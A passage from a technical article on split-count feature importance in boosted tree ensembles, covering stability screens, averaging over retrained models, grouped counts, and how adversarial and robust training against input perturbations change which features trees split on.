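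$$Z_{jk} = \frac{|\hat p_j - \hat p_k|}{\sqrt{\bigl(\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j) + \hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)\bigr)/T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

where $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of trees after a correction for the fact that each tree depends on earlier ones. For 100 trees with shrinkage of 0.1, it is about 74. A value below 1.96 flags the pair as possibly unstable. Features that appear in 60 and 45 of those 100 trees score 1.8, so the screen flags them. Features that appear in 65 and 45 score 2.5 and pass.

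The screen records whether a tree uses a feature, not how many times. In the heating model, temperature and wind each appear in all three trees, so their proportions are equal even though their split counts are 4 and 3. When trees are deep, many features may appear in nearly all of them, and the proportions are then a poor measure of how heavily the model uses each feature.

On the breast cancer data, the screen flagged 49 pairs, of which 46 really did change order in more than 10% of retrained models. That is a precision of 94%. Results on other datasets varied widely:

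| Dataset | Features | Share of pairs that are unstable | Precision of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 31% | 100% |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 35% | 100% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 39% | 94% |
| Credit-g | 20 | 25% | 67% |
| Communities & Crime | 126 | 38% | 67% |
| Digits | 64 | 28% | 58% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 33% | 50% |
| Ames Housing | 76 | 23% | 48% |

Caraker and colleagues summarise this as 94–100% on small, clean datasets and 48–67% on high-dimensional ones, where splits are spread thinly. Diabetes and Credit-g are small but don't fit that summary. Even 48% is better than flagging pairs at random.

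The bigger problem is that the screen found only 27% of the unstable pairs in the breast cancer data. First-mover bias may be one reason. The screen flags features that a model uses about equally often, but if one of two interchangeable features gains an early lead, the model uses it more often. By the split-count formulas above, the two would appear in 84 and 16 of 100 stumps and score about 11, so the screen would not flag them even though either is equally likely to rank first. The recommended workflow treats a single model's ranking as reliable if the screen flags nothing, which is unsafe when the screen misses so many unstable pairs.

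### Averaging over retrained models

The obvious remedy is to train several models and average their scores. For split counts, it makes sense to average each feature's share of the splits, so that models with more trees don't dominate. The published tests of this remedy average SHAP values instead.

Averaging over seeds did as well as DASH in the simulation above, so DASH's selection of models isn't necessary there. DASH did better with nonlinear effects (a stability of 0.887 against 0.857 at a correlation of 0.9) and on real data with heavy overlap. On the breast cancer data, stability was 0.376 for the best tuned model, 0.862 for the average over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. On a dataset of superconducting materials, averaging the most accurate models did best, with a stability of 0.976 against 0.964 for DASH.

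The retrained models have to differ from one another. The sample code from Caraker and colleagues trains the same model 25 times, because it changes only the seed and leaves row sampling at XGBoost's default. They give that default as 0.8, but it is 1, which means no sampling.

The number of models needed to rank two features reliably depends on how close their average importances are. For a 5% chance of getting the order wrong, it is about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For worst perimeter and worst area, that is about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report that the reversals stop when 50 models are averaged, but they had trained only 50, so every average of 50 used the same models and gave the same order.

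As in the BART experiments with noise features, a stable result can still be due to chance in the dataset. When Caraker and colleagues varied both the dataset and the training seed, the choice of model caused 41% of the variation in a single tuned model's importance scores and the data caused 38%. With DASH, the model's share fell to 16% and the data's share rose to 74%. Two interchangeable features will almost never have exactly equal averages in a finite dataset, so the analyst still has to decide how small a difference to treat as a tie.

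Averaged counts also no longer describe one particular model. If the deployed model relies on perimeter and ignores area, an average that assigns importance to both is wrong about that model, so the model's own counts are the right ones to use for debugging.

Even when the aim is to learn about the data, spreading credit among correlated features can give importance to a feature that has no effect. Caraker and colleagues tested a feature with a real effect alongside one with no effect, at a correlation of 0.9. The feature with no effect got 6.8% of the importance in the best tuned model, 7.4% with averaging over seeds and 8.9% with DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

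Random forests, which build their trees independently, can spread importance across correlated features enough to rank noise features above real ones. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) measured gain in 1,000 simulations of random forests. The real features ranked highest when all features were independent or equally correlated, but noise features ranked highest when some correlations were stronger than others.

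Agreement among boosted models is also no evidence that other kinds of model would rank the features the same way. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. Tree models trained on the same split of the data agreed almost perfectly, while tree and linear models often disagreed. Averaging more boosted trees can't remove a bias they all share.

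### Adding up counts within a group

The other remedy is to report one count for the whole group, since split counts can be added without double counting. In the heating example, Celsius and Fahrenheit together have four splits however training divides them, so temperature again ranks above wind. Mean absolute SHAP values are harder to combine by addition, because contributions from two features can cancel in a single prediction.

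There is some evidence that rankings between groups are steadier than rankings within them. In simulations at a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that features in the same group changed order in 48% of comparisons between seeds, compared with less than 2% for features in different groups. They recommend reporting a group's total and describing its members as interchangeable. This needs only one model, but it doesn't identify which member matters, even when one is the real cause and the rest are only correlated with it.

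Grouping features also requires a rule for what counts as a group. Caraker and colleagues use a correlation above 0.5 as the cutoff, but feature A may pass that cutoff with B, and B with C, while A and C are nearly uncorrelated. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) notes that there are many competing definitions of group importance and proposes one for additive models, which predict by summing a separate function of each feature. Among these models, explainable boosting machines are designed to divide a shared signal evenly between highly correlated features, while others may be designed to give it all to one.

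Removing redundant columns before training keeps the splits from being divided among them. Dropping exact copies loses no information, but dropping partly overlapping features changes the model and may discard useful information.

Group totals also favour large groups. Ten weak features with 20 splits each total 200, more than one strong feature with 150, and if the weak features are numeric, some of their splits will be due to chance. Dividing by the number of features overcorrects, because adding a second copy of the temperature would then halve the group's score. It is better to compare the group's total with its total in models trained on shuffled outcomes, as for single features.

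## How adversarial and robust training choose splits

Normal training treats every recorded value as exact. Some features become unreliable if someone can slightly alter their values before they reach the model. Adversarial and robust training account for such changes and split less often on those features, so split counts can change completely even when the data stay the same.

### The adversary and the radius

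Most of this research assumes an adversary who knows the whole model and can change every feature of an input at once, each by up to a fixed amount. That amount is the radius, $\epsilon$, and it applies after scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. With two classes labelled $y = -1$ and $y = 1$, the model predicts the sign of its output $F(x)$, so $yF(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. The model is robust on an input if

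$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\,F(x+\delta) > 0$$

where $\delta$ lists the changes to the features and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest of them in size.

The robust test error is the percentage of test examples that fail this condition. It includes examples that the model already gets wrong, since the adversary can leave them unchanged. If a model misclassifies 5 of 100 test examples and the adversary can make it misclassify another 20, its test error is 5% and its robust test error is 25%.

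A threshold close to many data points is fragile because small changes can move those points across it. For a single split, the worst-case accuracy is the ordinary accuracy minus the share of examples that are correctly classified and lie within the perturbation radius of the threshold. If a feature's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fifth of the examples lie within 0.1 of a threshold at 0.5. Normal training ignores how close examples are to the threshold, because gain depends only on which side each one is on.

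Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* with ten points and two features. A split on one feature classifies eight points correctly, but all ten are close enough to its threshold for an adversary to move them across. Moving only the eight correctly classified points reduces accuracy from 0.8 to 0. A split on the other feature has an accuracy of 0.7, which no allowed change can reduce. Normal training chooses the first split, and robust training chooses the second.

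Normally trained ensembles aren't always fragile, though. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used an exact search for harmful changes to test models that detect network attacks. Even at a perturbation radius of 0.5, an XGBoost model would detect at least 99.3% of the attacks. The paper doesn't establish why, but wide gaps between the classes or the test's limits on the adversary could explain it.

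### Two features to compare the methods

A small dataset of 100 examples, 50 in each class, shows how each training method responds. Feature A is 0.45 for every negative example and 0.55 for every positive one, so it separates the classes perfectly. Feature B is 0.1 for 45 of the negatives and 0.9 for the other 5, while it is 0.9 for 45 of the positives and 0.1 for the other 5, so a split on it classifies 90% of the examples correctly. A few extra examples with extreme values, which the calculations ignore, extend the range of both features to 0 and 1.

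With squared error and an initial prediction of zero, a split on A has a gain of 50 and a split on B has a gain of 32. Normal training therefore splits on A at 0.5. Shrinkage leaves every example with the same error, so each later stump also splits on A. After 100 stumps, A has a split count of 100 and B has 0.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the normal way of choosing splits and changes the data. Andriushchenko and Hein follow a recipe that goes back to work by Alex Kantchelian and colleagues in 2016. Each round of boosting has three steps:

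1. Attack the current ensemble by searching for a harmful change to each training example.
2. Combine the altered examples, with their original labels, with an equal number of unaltered ones.
3. Fit the next tree to the mixture in the usual way.

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient of the loss, but a tree's output is flat between thresholds and has no useful gradient. Andriushchenko and Hein instead use a random search called the cube attack. On each try, every feature has a 50% chance of staying where it is and a 25% chance each of moving up or down by $2\epsilon$. If this takes a feature outside the allowed range, the attack moves it back to the nearest end. The attack keeps the new point only if it lowers $yF$. Training runs ten tries per example in each round, starting from the changes found in the previous round.

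The step of $2\epsilon$ can move a feature from one end of its range to the other, so any feature that moves ends up at an endpoint, and the attack can miss a harmful value in between. Andriushchenko and Hein think this is unlikely to matter for small radii, and in their tests the attack usually came close to the exact worst case.

In the two-feature example with a radius of 0.3, the first tree splits on A at 0.5 because there is no earlier ensemble to attack. Each try of the attack then has a one-in-four chance of moving A in the harmful direction, so at least one of ten tries succeeds about 94% of the time. A successful attack moves A from 0.45 to 0.75 for the negatives and from 0.55 to 0.25 for the positives. B's values may change too, but they can't cross 0.5.

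If every attack succeeds and shrinkage is 0.1, the best split on A now has a gain of about 20 per 100 examples, while B still has 32, so the second tree splits on B first. If the tree has a second level, both splits there are on A. The mixture has positives at 0.25 and 0.55 and negatives at 0.45 and 0.75, so further thresholds on A can still separate some of the examples that B gets wrong. The second tree then has two splits on A and one on B, although A is useless against this adversary. The new splits on A fit where this attack put the examples, and the next attack can put them elsewhere.

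Chen and colleagues also point out that the first trees are trained before the attacks have found many adversarial examples. Boosting never revises these trees, so the final ensemble still contains its most fragile ones. Neural networks don't have this problem because adversarial training keeps updating the whole network.

Retraining from scratch avoids the weak first trees. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) attacks a finished XGBoost model at a radius of 0.3, adds altered copies equal to 25% of the training set, and trains a new model on the combined data. In the two-feature example, a split on A at 0.5 would be right for 80% of the enlarged training set and a split on B for 90%, so even the first tree would use B. However, the altered copies were made to exploit the old model's thresholds, and the new model has different ones.

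Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019), in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, include every kind of change the adversary could make instead of one attack per example. This is possible because trees can only use a limited set of thresholds. Two altered versions of an example that fall between the same thresholds on every feature always reach the same leaves, so training needs only one of them. The method then minimises a smooth approximation of the largest loss over the remaining versions:

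$$\log \sum_{z \in A(x)} e^{\ell(F(z),\,y)}$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of versions and $\ell$ is the loss. At a radius of 0.3, every example in the two-feature data has versions on both sides of A's threshold, so a split on A can't lower the largest loss.

### Scoring each split by its worst case

Chen and colleagues change the score of a split and leave the data unchanged. For a threshold $b$, they collect the examples within the radius of $b$ into an "ambiguity set", since the adversary can put each of these on either side. The robust score is the lowest gain the adversary can cause this way, and training chooses the split with the highest robust score. Only the feature being split matters, because changing other features can't move an example across this threshold.

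Finding the exact minimum is too slow, since 20 examples in the ambiguity set already allow more than a million arrangements. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues try only four:

- leave every example where it is
- move the whole ambiguity set to the right
- move the whole ambiguity set to the left
- swap the sides of all the examples in the ambiguity set

The approximate score is the lowest of the four gains:

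$$RS \approx \min\{S_1, S_2, S_3, S_4\}$$

At a radius of 0.3, all 100 examples are in the ambiguity set for the split on A at 0.5. Leaving them in place gives a gain of 50, and so does swapping them, because gain doesn't depend on which class is on which side. Moving them all to one side gives a gain of 0, so A's score is 0. B has no examples within 0.3 of its threshold of 0.5, so it keeps its gain of 32, and training uses B from the first tree onwards. At a radius of 0.04, A's ambiguity set is empty, so A keeps its gain of 50 and training chooses it again.

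Trying only four arrangements can make a split look more robust than it is. Suppose 10 negatives are safely on the left of a threshold and 10 positives are safely on the right. The ambiguity set has another 5 examples of each class on each side. The four gains are 5, 6.7, 6.7 and 5, so the score is 5. But the adversary could move all the ambiguous positives to the left and all the ambiguous negatives to the right. Both sides would then have equal numbers of each class, so the true worst-case gain is 0. Training can therefore give a feature splits that are worthless under attack.

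The choice of candidate thresholds also affects which features training can use. The method for boosted trees tests the midpoints between neighbouring values. Suppose a feature has negatives at 0.2, positives at 0.7 and one stray example at 0.45, and the perturbation radius is 0.2. The midpoints are 0.325 and 0.575. A perturbation can move every negative across the first or every positive across the second. Only the stray example could cross a threshold at 0.45, but the method doesn't test that threshold.

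Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, avoid this problem by trying thresholds at each value and one radius on either side of it. They also replace the approximate search with a formula for the worst-case impurity after a split. Their method, GROOT, trains single trees and random forests.

### The exact worst case for stumps

The robust score treats each split on its own, but an adversary attacks the whole ensemble. Andriushchenko and Hein compute the worst case for the ensemble exactly when every tree is a stump. As described earlier, such an ensemble is a sum of step functions $g_j$, one per feature. The adversary can change each feature independently, so the worst case separates in the same way:

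$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} yF(x+\delta) = \sum_j \min_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} y\,g_j(x_j+\delta_j)$$

Each minimum on the right involves one feature and a function with finitely many flat pieces. Checking every piece within the radius gives the exact minimum without searching over combinations of features. The loss falls as $yF$ rises, so the worst-case loss is the loss at the minimum of $yF$.

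Adding a stump on feature $j$ affects only that feature's term. Write $G_k(x_i, y_i)$ for the worst-case contribution of feature $k$ to example $i$. Training then chooses the feature $j$, threshold $b$ and outputs $w_l$ and $w_r$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L\Big(\sum_{k \ne j} G_k(x_i,y_i) + \min_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} y_i\big[g_j(x_{ij}+\delta_j) + w_l + w_r\,\mathbf{1}[x_{ij}+\delta_j \ge b]\big]\Big)$$

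For each candidate threshold, this is a convex problem in $w_l$ and $w_r$, so every local minimum is global. The candidates lie just beyond the radius on either side of each training value. If several neighbouring thresholds are equally good, training uses the middle of their range, which keeps the threshold as far from the data as possible.

Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, $e^{-yF}$, and limit leaf values to between −1 and 1. In the two-feature example, the average loss starts at 1. At a radius of 0.04, the best stump on A lowers it to 0.37 and the best stump on B lowers it to 0.60, so training picks A. At a radius of 0.3, the adversary can move every example to either side of a split on A at 0.5, so each example gets the worse of the stump's two outputs. The best such stump has equal outputs on both sides, which is the same as no split. The best stump on B still lowers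 the loss to 0.60, so training splits on B instead.

### A bound for deeper trees

With deeper trees, one split on temperature may decide whether a split on wind matters, so the features no longer separate. Finding the exact worst case for an ensemble of such trees is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Andriushchenko and Hein instead let the adversary attack each tree separately:

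$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} yF(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y f_t(x+\delta)$$

For each tree $f_t$, the calculation finds the worst value among the leaves that the input could reach within the radius. If the sum of these values over all trees is positive, no allowed change can flip the prediction. If it isn't, the input may still be safe, because reaching the worst leaf in each tree may require different changes to the same feature.

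For example, take an input at 0.5 and a radius of 0.15. One stump lowers $yF$ by 1 if the feature falls below 0.4, and another lowers it by 1 if the feature rises above 0.6. An adversary can cause only one of these reductions, but the bound counts both. Training with the bound may therefore avoid pairs of splits on the same feature that the exact calculation would allow. In practice, the bound gave nearly the same robust test error as the exact calculation for most of the robust models tested.

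Training builds each new tree from the top down. Every example starts with its worst-case total from the earlier trees. If an example is within the radius of a new threshold, it gets the worse of the two outputs, and later splits in both branches must include it. The method scores every candidate split by the resulting bound on the loss and keeps the best one.

A split can improve the bound in its own branch without improving it for the whole tree, because the bound uses the worst branch each example can reach. Training therefore prunes each tree after growing it, removing splits that don't lower the bound overall. This lowers split counts by discarding some splits that helped only in their own branch.

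### How the radius and the scaling change the counts

For either feature in the example, a split halfway between the classes is safe only if the radius is less than half the gap between them. That limit is 0.05 for A and 0.4 for B:

| Radius | Worst-case accuracy, A | Worst-case accuracy, B | Feature that gets the splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | A |
| 0.04 | 100% | 90% | A |
| 0.3 | 0% | 90% | B |
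| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | neither |
| 0.04, after A's range doubles | 0% | 90% | B |

In an ensemble of robust stumps, raising the radius from 0.04 to 0.3 reduces A's split share from 100% to zero, even though A is equally informative about the unaltered data at both radii. The share drops to zero because A's thresholds are unsafe at the larger radius.

The last row shows the effect of adding a single outlier whose value of A is twice the previous maximum. Rescaling the feature to run from 0 to 1 now halves all the other values, which puts the classes at 0.225 and 0.275. The adversary can make the two classes overlap with the same radius of 0.04, so A gets no splits. The outlier has doubled the change the adversary can make in A's original units.

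In the heating data, temperature runs from 0 to 12 °C and wind from 2 to 8 m/s, so a radius of 0.1 allows changes of 1.2 °C and 0.6 m/s. One extra day at −12 °C would raise the allowed temperature change to 2.4 °C, even though the thermometer is just as accurate. The rescaling itself wouldn't affect normal training, because trees depend only on the order of the values.

Published studies also scale their features differently. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) scales features from −1 to 1 but takes its radii from earlier studies. Chen and colleagues scale from 0 to 1, as do Andriushchenko and Hein. On the breast cancer data, all three studies use a radius of 0.3, which is 15% of a feature's range in the first study and 30% in the other two. Split counts from these models therefore aren't comparable.

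Chen and colleagues note that one can instead set a separate radius for each feature, which makes scaling unnecessary. If the radius for temperature is 1.2 °C, an outlier in the data doesn't change how far the adversary can shift a temperature. Someone has to decide how far each feature could realistically change, but that judgment is a better basis for the radius than the most extreme value in the dataset.

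Yes/no features take the values 0 and 1, so a perturbation with a radius below 0.5 can't move an example across a threshold at 0.5. Robust training therefore treats these features as impossible to alter, even if an adversary could easily lie about them. This should counteract some of the bias towards features with many distinct values, because those features usually have examples close to every threshold, but it introduces a bias towards yes/no features. Andriushchenko and Hein say that their method is meant for continuous features.

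When a categorical feature has more than two values, the numbering of its categories affects which splits are safe. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, number the categories in order and acknowledge that this creates unequal distances between them. With five categories at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for example, a radius of 0.3 lets the adversary change a category only to its neighbours in the numbering.

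### Choosing the radius

According to Gerlach and colleagues, earlier studies chose the radius for each dataset arbitrarily. On a diabetes dataset, Chen and colleagues use 0.2, while Andriushchenko and Hein use 0.05 so that robust models can remain about as accurate as normal ones. A safe gap between classes has to be wider than twice the radius, so reducing the radius from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers this threshold from 0.4 to 0.1 and may make many more features usable.

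Gerlach and colleagues set the radius from the adversary's success rate against a normally trained random forest:

$$1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

In the earlier example with a test error of 5% and a robust test error of 25%, this success rate is 1 − 75/95, or 21%. Their algorithm adjusts the radius until the success rate is about 10%. The resulting radius still depends on the forest, since deeper trees led to smaller radii on the larger or more complex datasets. They use this radius only for testing, and tune the training radius together with the other settings. The final model's split counts therefore depend on a training radius chosen for performance, not for how well it describes a realistic change in the features.

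### Methods that restrict features in other ways

GROOT lets the user describe the adversary in more detail. Each feature can have its own radius, different limits for increases and decreases, or no allowed change. The user can also let only one class move, which suits spam detection because only spammers have a reason to disguise themselves. In the two-feature example, if only positives can move and A can only increase, the split on A is safe at any radius because the positives are already above the threshold.

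GROOT also has a setting, $\rho$, for how many of the examples within reach of a threshold the adversary can move, as a fraction. At a radius of 0.3, A's worst-case accuracy is $1-\rho$ instead of 0, so GROOT would choose A if $\rho$ is below 0.1 and B if it is above. Changing $\rho$ can therefore reverse the feature ranking at a fixed radius.

Guo and colleagues allow a split only if it lowers the number of training examples that the tree gets wrong in the worst case. This is stricter than requiring a positive gain. For example, splitting a group that is 90% negative into groups that are 98% and 82% negative has a positive gain, but both new leaves still predict "negative", so the number of errors stays the same. A feature that only makes predictions more or less confident may therefore get no splits under this rule, even if it would get many when splits are chosen by gain.

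Other methods limit how often an ensemble can use the same feature. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) modifies LightGBM so that thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the radius apart. Changing a feature within the radius can then affect at most one tree's use of it, which makes robustness much faster to check. If features are scaled from 0 to 1, at most 13 trees can use the same feature at a radius of 0.04, and at most two at a radius of 0.3. In an ensemble of stumps, which split only once, these limits are also the feature's highest possible split counts, however informative it is.

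This rule doesn't make the first threshold safe. At a radius of 0.3, the first tree in the two-feature example would still split on A at 0.5, because the method scores splits by normal gain. Later trees then couldn't use A, since every threshold between the two classes is too close to 0.5. Even so, *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) found that ensembles built under the same rule, but with majority voting, were generally more robust than ordinary ones, though somewhat less accurate.

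Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) divide the features into blocks and train each model in the ensemble on one block, to stop the adversary from affecting most of the models (*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*). A feature then competes for splits only with others in its block, so a weak feature can get a high count if the rest of its block is weaker.

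In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues score splits under random noise instead of the worst case. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.3, A would be right about 57% of the time and B about 83%. A becomes less useful gradually as the noise grows, with no sudden cutoff at half the gap. In one version of the method, training fits a single stump to each feature, discards those that separate the classes too poorly, and gives the rest equal weight. Every split count is then 0 or 1, so the counts show which features were kept but can't rank them.

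## Split counts in normal, adversarially trained and robust ensembles

In the two-feature example, raising the radius from 0.04 to 0.3 moved every split from one feature to the other. Features in real data rarely differ so sharply, so experiments are needed to show how much robust training changes split counts in practice. The most direct evidence is a short appendix by Andriushchenko and Hein, who plot how often normal, adversarially trained and robust ensembles split on each feature. They discuss the plots in one paragraph and give no numbers for individual features, so any conclusion depends heavily on which ensembles the plots compare.

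### Five datasets, three ensembles

The plots cover five problems with two classes each. One uses a breast cancer dataset with 10 features. In two others, the model distinguishes 1 from 5 or 2 from 6 in images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 features, one per pixel. The last two use photographs of traffic signs, and the model distinguishes a speed limit of 100 from a roadworks sign, or a speed limit of 30 from one of 70. These photographs have 3,072 features each because every pixel has three colour values.

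For breast cancer, the radius of 0.3 comes from Chen and colleagues. The radii for the images come from research on neural networks: 0.3 for the digits and 8/255, or about 0.031, for the signs. With trees of depth 4, the three kinds of ensemble had these errors (test error first, then robust test error):

| Dataset | Radius | Normal | Adversarially trained | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7%, 81.0% | 0.0%, 27.0% | 0.7%, 6.6% |
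| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 0.1%, 90.7% | 1.3%, 9.0% | 0.2%, 1.3% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.4%, 89.6% | 2.3%, 15.1% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| Signs: 100 and roadworks | 0.031 | 0.9%, 6.0% | 1.0%, 8.4% | 2.6%, 4.7% |
| Signs: 30 and 70 | 0.031 | 14.2%, 31.4% | 16.2%, 26.7% | 13.8%, 20.9% |

The normal and robust ensembles each misclassify one of the 137 examples in the breast cancer test set. An adversary can raise that to 111 for the normal ensemble and nine for the robust one. The three ensembles are almost equally accurate on unaltered data but differ greatly under attack, which makes their split counts worth comparing.

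Adversarial training has a higher robust error than robust training on all five datasets, and a higher one than normal training on the 100 and roadworks signs. For those signs, the exact search gives a robust error of 8.4% for the adversarially trained ensemble and 6.0% for the normal one. The cube attack, which supplied the altered examples for training, succeeds or finds an existing error on 5.7% and 5.8% of test images, so the difference doesn't show up in its results. In slides for a 2019 talk, Andriushchenko and Hein conclude that adversarial training doesn't work well for boosted trees, although it does for neural networks.

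### What they saw in the plots

Andriushchenko and Hein report that, on every dataset, robust training changed how often the ensembles used each feature. On breast cancer, the robust ensemble split much less often than the normal and adversarially trained ensembles on features such as texture, concave points, area, radius and compactness. On both pairs of digits, it split more often on pixels near the border of the image. On the traffic signs, all three ensembles relied mainly on a few pixels.

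The paper doesn't explain why the robust ensembles favoured different features. The breast cancer result would fit the mechanism in the two-feature example if the classes had similar values on the neglected features, since a radius of 0.3 would then make most thresholds unsafe. But the appendix doesn't show how those features are distributed. The border result is harder to explain. It may have nothing to do with robustness, because an ensemble with more trees has more splits available for minor pixels.

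### Three trees against 78

Andriushchenko and Hein used validation data to choose how many trees to keep, and the choices were very uneven. A tree of depth 4 has at most 15 splits, so each ensemble has a maximum number of splits, shown in brackets:

| Dataset | Normal | Adversarially trained | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 78 trees (1,170) | 3 trees (45) | 46 trees (690) |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 72 trees (1,080) | 5 trees (75) | 126 trees (1,890) |
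| Digits 2 and 6 | 79 trees (1,185) | 6 trees (90) | 88 trees (1,320) |
| Signs: 100 and roadworks | 148 trees (2,220) | 40 trees (600) | 105 trees (1,575) |
| Signs: 30 and 70 | 148 trees (2,220) | 26 trees (390) | 148 trees (2,220) |

The adversarially trained ensemble for digits 1 and 5 has at most 75 splits for 784 pixels, so at least 709 pixels must have a count of zero, however adversarial training affects the choice of features. The robust ensemble has 25 times as many trees and could split on every pixel twice. If the plots show raw counts, its map could reach closer to the border just because of the extra trees.

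The actual split counts are probably lower, because training leaves small nodes unsplit and robust training also prunes its trees. The imbalance at depth 4 also appears at depth 2, where the ensembles for digits 1 and 5 have 192, 7 and 140 trees.

Some of these sizes also reflect an arbitrary training limit of 150 trees of depth 4. Three of the four largest traffic-sign ensembles have 148 trees, and might have had many more splits with a higher limit. Ensemble size also varies between robust methods. In a comparison on digits 1 and 5, Chen and colleagues' method performed best on the validation data with 1,000 trees, while Andriushchenko and Hein's performed best with 126.

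### Raw counts or shares?

Whether this matters depends on which ensembles the feature plots show and whether the plots show counts or shares. Andriushchenko and Hein specify neither, but they say that their threshold histograms show trees of depth 4. Ecosyste.ms' *max-andr/provably-robust-boosting*, an index page that reproduces the README of their code, lists one notebook as the source of both the feature plots and the histograms, so the same ensembles probably appear in both. The README describes feature importance as the number of times a feature was used for a split. This suggests a raw count, but the counts could still have been divided by the total afterwards.

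The breast cancer result, however, hints that the plot shows shares of splits or uses ensembles of other sizes. The adversarially trained ensemble has at most 45 splits across all ten features. If the plot shows raw counts for these ensembles, and the robust ensemble splits much less often than the adversarially trained one on the five named features, then the robust ensemble has fewer than 45 splits on those five together, out of as many as 690. That is possible but less plausible.

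The comparison with the normal ensemble is weak if the counts are raw. On breast cancer, the robust ensemble has 41% fewer trees, so its raw counts could be 41% lower for every feature with no change in the shares. The comparison with the adversarially trained ensemble holds whether or not the counts are raw. The robust ensemble has 15 times as many trees, yet it still splits less often on the named features. Ensemble size cannot explain this, because more trees would tend to raise the counts.

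For the digits 1 and 5, the robust ensemble has 75% more trees than the normal one, which could account for its extra splits near the border. Andriushchenko and Hein report the same pattern for 2 and 6, where the robust ensemble has only 11% more trees, so size is unlikely to explain the difference between normal and robust training on that pair. The adversarially trained ensemble has only six trees, so we would learn almost nothing about the border by comparing raw split counts with it.

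### What shares cannot repair

Dividing each count by the ensemble's total puts all three ensembles on the same scale, but a small ensemble still shows less detail than a large one. In an ensemble with 75 splits, one split is a share of 1.3%, about ten times what each of the 784 pixels would get if the splits were spread equally. Every pixel the ensemble uses will therefore look important, and the rest will be blank. In an ensemble with 1,890 splits, one split is a share of 0.05%.

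Single-pixel shares may also be noisy in the larger ensembles. An earlier version of the paper says that training searched at most 100 features for each split. If the final experiments did the same and drew those features at random, each pixel in the digit images would have been considered at about one split in eight. Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, so the split would go to whichever was available. A pattern across a whole region, such as the border, is therefore more reliable than the brightness of one pixel on the map.

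Shares also depend on how far training has gone. The strongest features have the largest shares at the start and lose some of that lead as training adds trees, as the earlier table of tree numbers showed. An ensemble of three trees is still at the start. On breast cancer the shrinkage is 0.01, so with squared error, three trees that each fully fit the remaining error would remove only about 3% of the initial error. The experiments use the exponential loss, but the steps are similarly small. A three-tree ensemble can still classify well because the predicted class depends only on the sign of the output.

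The first tree in an adversarially trained ensemble is in effect a normal one, which is a further problem when the ensemble is very small. That tree makes up a third of the breast cancer ensemble and a fifth of the ensemble for digits 1 and 5. If the adversarially trained and normal ensembles use similar features on breast cancer, this shared tree may be part of the reason. Comparing the first three trees of each ensemble would remove the difference in size but not this overlap.

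The last difficulty is that splits can differ greatly in what they contribute. The README includes the log of a robust training run on breast cancer with 50 trees of depth up to 4:

| Trees | Test error | Upper bound on robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92% | 10.95% |
| 5 | 2.92% | 10.95% |
| 10 | 2.19% | 10.22% |
| 15 | 2.19% | 10.22% |
| 20 | 2.19% | 10.22% |
| 25 | 2.19% | 10.22% |
| 30 | 1.46% | 8.03% |
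| 40 | 1.46% | 7.30% |
| 50 | 0.73% | 6.57% |

The first tree alone is robust on 122 of the 137 test examples, and the next 49 trees add only six more. Neither error changes at any checkpoint between the 10th tree and the 25th, while the ensemble gains up to 225 splits. These trees may still move the outputs in a useful direction that shows up in the errors later.

For breast cancer, the exact robust method chose two stumps, so at least eight of the ten features have a split count of zero. The robust test error is 10.9%, compared with 6.6% for the 46 deeper trees, which may split on all ten features. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, the method chose a single stump, which gives one feature a split share of 100%. The stump's robust test error is 31.8%, compared with 35.7% for nine robust trees of depth 4, so a much wider spread of splits doesn't necessarily mean a more robust model.

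### The missing thresholds

Two ensembles can also have the same split counts but differ greatly in robustness, because split counts don't include the thresholds. Demirören (2025), in *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees*, gives a car insurance example with two trees that each split once, on the driver's blood alcohol level. The first tree refuses a claim if the level was above the legal limit of 0.05, and the second refuses it above 0.03. If many accidents involve drivers just over 0.05, a slight change to the recorded level can turn a refusal into a payment in the first tree but not in the second.

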